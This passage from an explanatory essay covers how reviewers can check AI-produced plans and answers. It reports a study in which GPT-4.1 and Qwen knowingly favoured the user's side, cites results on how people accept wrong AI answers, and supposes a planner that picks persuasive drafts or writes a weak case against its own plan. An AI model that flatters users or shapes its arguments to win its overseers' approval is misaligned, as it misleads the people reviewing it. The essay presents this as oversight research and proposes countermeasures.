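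The researchers then showed each model the verdict of a copy that didn't know which person was the user. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. For Qwen, the figures were 94% and 89%. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", meaning they favoured the user despite having seen an unbiased answer.

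The models now had the unbiased answer, so lacking it no longer excuses them, but this doesn't establish that they intended to favour the user. A model that already leaned toward the user's side, for whatever reason, would rate a verdict for the user as more plausible, just as readers rate a study more highly when it fits their beliefs. The models also gave one-word answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether their reasons would have changed when the labels were swapped. A reviewer can test this by swapping the labels and comparing the arguments. Unlike training a model to confess, this only requires being able to ask the model questions.

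Asking for the opposite case is useful when the reviewer suspects that something is missing but doesn't know what. In Palod and colleagues' study, half of the AI's answers were wrong. When people saw no reasons, they accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers and 60.4% of the right ones. When they saw only reasons in favour, they accepted 58% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. When they saw arguments for and against, they accepted 46.9% of the wrong answers and 67.7% of the right ones. Compared with giving no reasons, giving arguments on both sides therefore helped people reject wrong answers without making them reject more right ones.

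Each group in the study had only 25 people, who together judged about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points could easily be due to chance. Palod and colleagues call the one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative. That is too harsh, because in their study people who saw those explanations judged 58.3% of the answers correctly, compared with 53.8% for people who saw none. A planner biased towards getting its plan accepted might also write a weak case against it. Asking a separate copy to argue against the plan by finding its most serious fault would make this harder.

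Checking the plan without its reasons protects the reviewer from a persuasive case, including one that the planner selected from a hundred drafts. This works best if the reviewer forms a judgment first, then reads the reasons for facts they missed. But hiding the reasons doesn't give reviewers expertise they lack, as the people who couldn't solve the problems showed. A reviewer who can't judge the pump software may still be able to test it on a spare pump not connected to a patient. The result of that test doesn't depend on what the planner wanted or how well it argues. Some plans can't be tested on a small scale, so the reviewer has to rely more on what the planner chose to mention.
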